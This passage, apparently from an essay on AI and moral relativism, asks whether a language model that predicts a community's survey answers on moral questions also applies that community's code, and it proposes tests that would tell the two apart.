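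A simple relativist might therefore ignore the premises and count only the verdicts on particular acts. Under this rule, which List calls conclusion-based, the man did nothing wrong because two thirds of his relatives think so. The rule works, but it leaves the community with a list of verdicts and no agreed reasons for them, so anyone who wanted to argue with the man about the football match would have to find reasons elsewhere. A premise-based rule instead takes the majority's view of the facts and principles and works out what follows. Under that rule he did something wrong, although most of his relatives think he didn't.

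Courts and religious councils have ways of choosing between such rules, but a country's population answering a survey usually doesn't. *Collective Wisdom* argues that a group needs an organised procedure to form collective judgments, which a random crowd of pedestrians lacks. If that is right, Kenyans as a whole may have no collective judgment on some questions that divide them, even though millions of them have individual judgments and a Kenyan court or church can form a collective one.

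It is hard to say how often this happens with moral opinions. The WVS can't be used to measure it because its ethics questions cover acts, not the principles behind them. Surveying the same people about a principle, the facts of a case and the verdict would show how common it is.

### Cases no survey has asked about

The churchgoers in Dworkin's example agree that men must not wear hats in church, but half think baby boys must take off their bonnets too and half think they can keep them on. Everyone knows how everyone else behaves and what they think, so there are no more facts about the community to discover. Yet each side believes the other is mistaken about what the rule requires.

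A model could correctly forecast that 50% of the congregation want babies' bonnets taken off in church. This would not help parents decide whether to remove their baby's bonnet, because they already know that people disagree. To settle the matter, the congregation would have to discuss why people remove their hats in church. Some might say that hats show disrespect and that parents can show disrespect through their child, while others might find this absurd. Dworkin argues that a practice can justify a rule that is broader or narrower than the practice itself.

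The predictor has a strong reply, which is that a model can also forecast what people would say about cases no survey has covered. Most new cases are easy. Even if the congregation has never had a red-haired member, everyone knows that a red-haired man would have to take off his hat. Dworkin accepts that Hart's theory covers such cases, which probably make up most of everyday life, and an accurate forecast of what people would say is enough for them.

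The difficult cases are those that divide people and those where people would change their first answer after thinking about it. The latter cases raise a question that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts to relativists. Is an act wrong because people think their code forbids it, or because the code's fundamental standards actually forbid it? If the fundamental standards determine what is wrong, a whole community can be mistaken about its own morality, and a model that matches the community's opinions will repeat the mistake.

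The encyclopedia uses slavery in the United States as its example. Relativists can point out that Americans were already arguing against slavery before the Civil War, and that people eventually accepted what their existing values implied. A forecaster in 1850 could have predicted white Americans' opinions of slavery perfectly without noticing that those opinions conflicted with their other beliefs.

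Some relativists reject the simple version of relativism for related reasons. David Copp ties wrongness to the code that a society would be rationally required to choose, given its values and basic needs. David Wong thinks more than one morality can be true, but that a society's acceptance isn't enough to make one true. Any plausible morality must, for example, include some principle of returning good for good. On either view, a model that predicted opinion perfectly would still have to identify which opinions a justified code would support.

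These versions of relativism make it harder to judge whether a model's answers are correct. Someone has to say what a community's fundamental standards are, and a dissident and a bishop may disagree about them. If a model's account of Moroccans' moral code contradicted their own, it would be hard to show that the model was wrong and even harder to show that it was right. A forecast of people's answers can be checked against a survey, which is a good practical reason to keep making such forecasts.

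### Predicting, applying and endorsing

Suppose a Catholic couple want the Church to annul their marriage. A pollster could predict how many people in their parish think it should. A canon lawyer who has lost her faith could work out whether the Church's rules allow it and give grounds a tribunal would accept. A devout neighbour might believe in the rules without knowing how they apply to this marriage.

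The pollster predicts a verdict. The lawyer applies the code, because she reaches the verdict through reasons that its adherents accept. Only the neighbour endorses the code. Nobody would expect the pollster to argue the couple's case, even if her polls were accurate, and the lawyer might be bad at guessing what the parish thinks.

For most purposes, people would want a model to have the lawyer's ability. A Moroccan who asks whether she may break an engagement needs to know which considerations matter where she lives and how they apply to her, but she doesn't need the model to share her religion. A model couldn't endorse the codes of all 90 societies in the everyday norms study, because the codes conflict. Its default answers are the closest thing to endorsement that researchers have measured, but it is unclear whether a model accepts a standard as Hart's churchgoer does.

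A forecast doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have memorised a table of survey results, relied on a rough idea of how conservative the country is, or worked through the considerations that people there would raise. For a question that appears in the World Values Survey, all three methods could give the same number. To tell them apart, researchers need questions on which the methods would give different answers.

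### Tests that would tell them apart

Researchers can test whether a model applies a community's code by choosing new cases that look like something the community permits but share the features of something it forbids, or the other way round. For example, a community might condemn lending money at interest. In one case, a man lends a friend 300 dollars and expects nothing extra, but the friend later brings him a gift worth 60. In another, a shopkeeper sells a phone for 300 dollars today or 360 paid over a year. A model that relies on the word "loan" would flag the first case but not the second. Researchers should record the model's verdicts before asking members of the community, who might agree with the model or judge both cases quite differently.

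Cao and colleagues tried part of this by testing models on survey questions left out of training, and Ziaei did the same with moral questions. But these were standard questions from a well-known survey, and the researchers didn't choose them to show whether a model relies on surface resemblance or on the community's reasons.

Researchers could also test whether a model predicts a community's exceptions, which the WVS questions leave out. For abortion, they could describe a pregnancy that followed a rape, one that threatened the woman's life and one that the family couldn't afford, then check whether the model's verdict changes between cases as community members' verdicts do. They should also change details that members consider irrelevant, such as the woman's name, and check that the model's verdict stays the same.

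The 90-society study varied the situation as well as the behaviour, and models followed the variation well within a country. The version of NormAd that supplies the local rule comes closest to testing whether models can apply a rule separately from whether they know it. Sensitivity to irrelevant changes may be the larger problem, since the models that judged conflicts from Reddit often changed their verdicts when the prompt's format changed.

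Researchers could also ask members of a community whether they accept the model's reasons. They would mix its explanations with some written by members and some by outsiders, and hide who wrote which. A plausible explanation might still have nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict, so researchers could then change the case so that the stated reason no longer applies. If the reason given for judging an elopement wrong is that it shames the family, they can describe an elopement that the family welcomed. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that reason. People also give reasons that have little to do with their verdicts, so members should take the same test.

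Dworkin's distinction suggests also asking whether an act would still be wrong if everyone in the community approved of it. Members would probably say that lying would still be wrong but wearing a hat in church would not. A model that treats morality as a list of popular opinions might say that neither would be wrong.

None of the following studies had members of a community judge a model's reasons for its verdict on an act, but each did part of this. People have rated the norms GPT-4o drew from films and the morals it gave for novels. Farid and colleagues sorted models' reasons into types, and EvalMORAAL used other models to judge reasons.

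The most informative test would use the cases where the model disagrees with the majority, all of which a forecasting score counts as errors. Researchers could show members of the community the model's verdict and its reason, give them time to discuss it, and ask whether the model had made a mistake by their own standards. Sometimes they would say that it had misunderstood them completely. But they might also say that it was right and that they hadn't thought of the case that way, as we would expect if the model had applied their code better than the average respondent.

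A fluent model could change people's answers just by arguing well. A persuasive Western argument, for example, might change some Moroccans' answers without showing anything about Moroccan morality. A second group should therefore read an equally good argument for the opposite verdict, and the researchers should ask everyone again some months later, as Bursztyn and colleagues did in Saudi Arabia. None of the studies described so far has tried anything like this.

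These tests need more of each participant's time than a survey does, but they may need far fewer participants. A congregation of forty people is too small to give a precise percentage for a model to predict, but its members could discuss a dozen difficult cases with the model and say where it went wrong.
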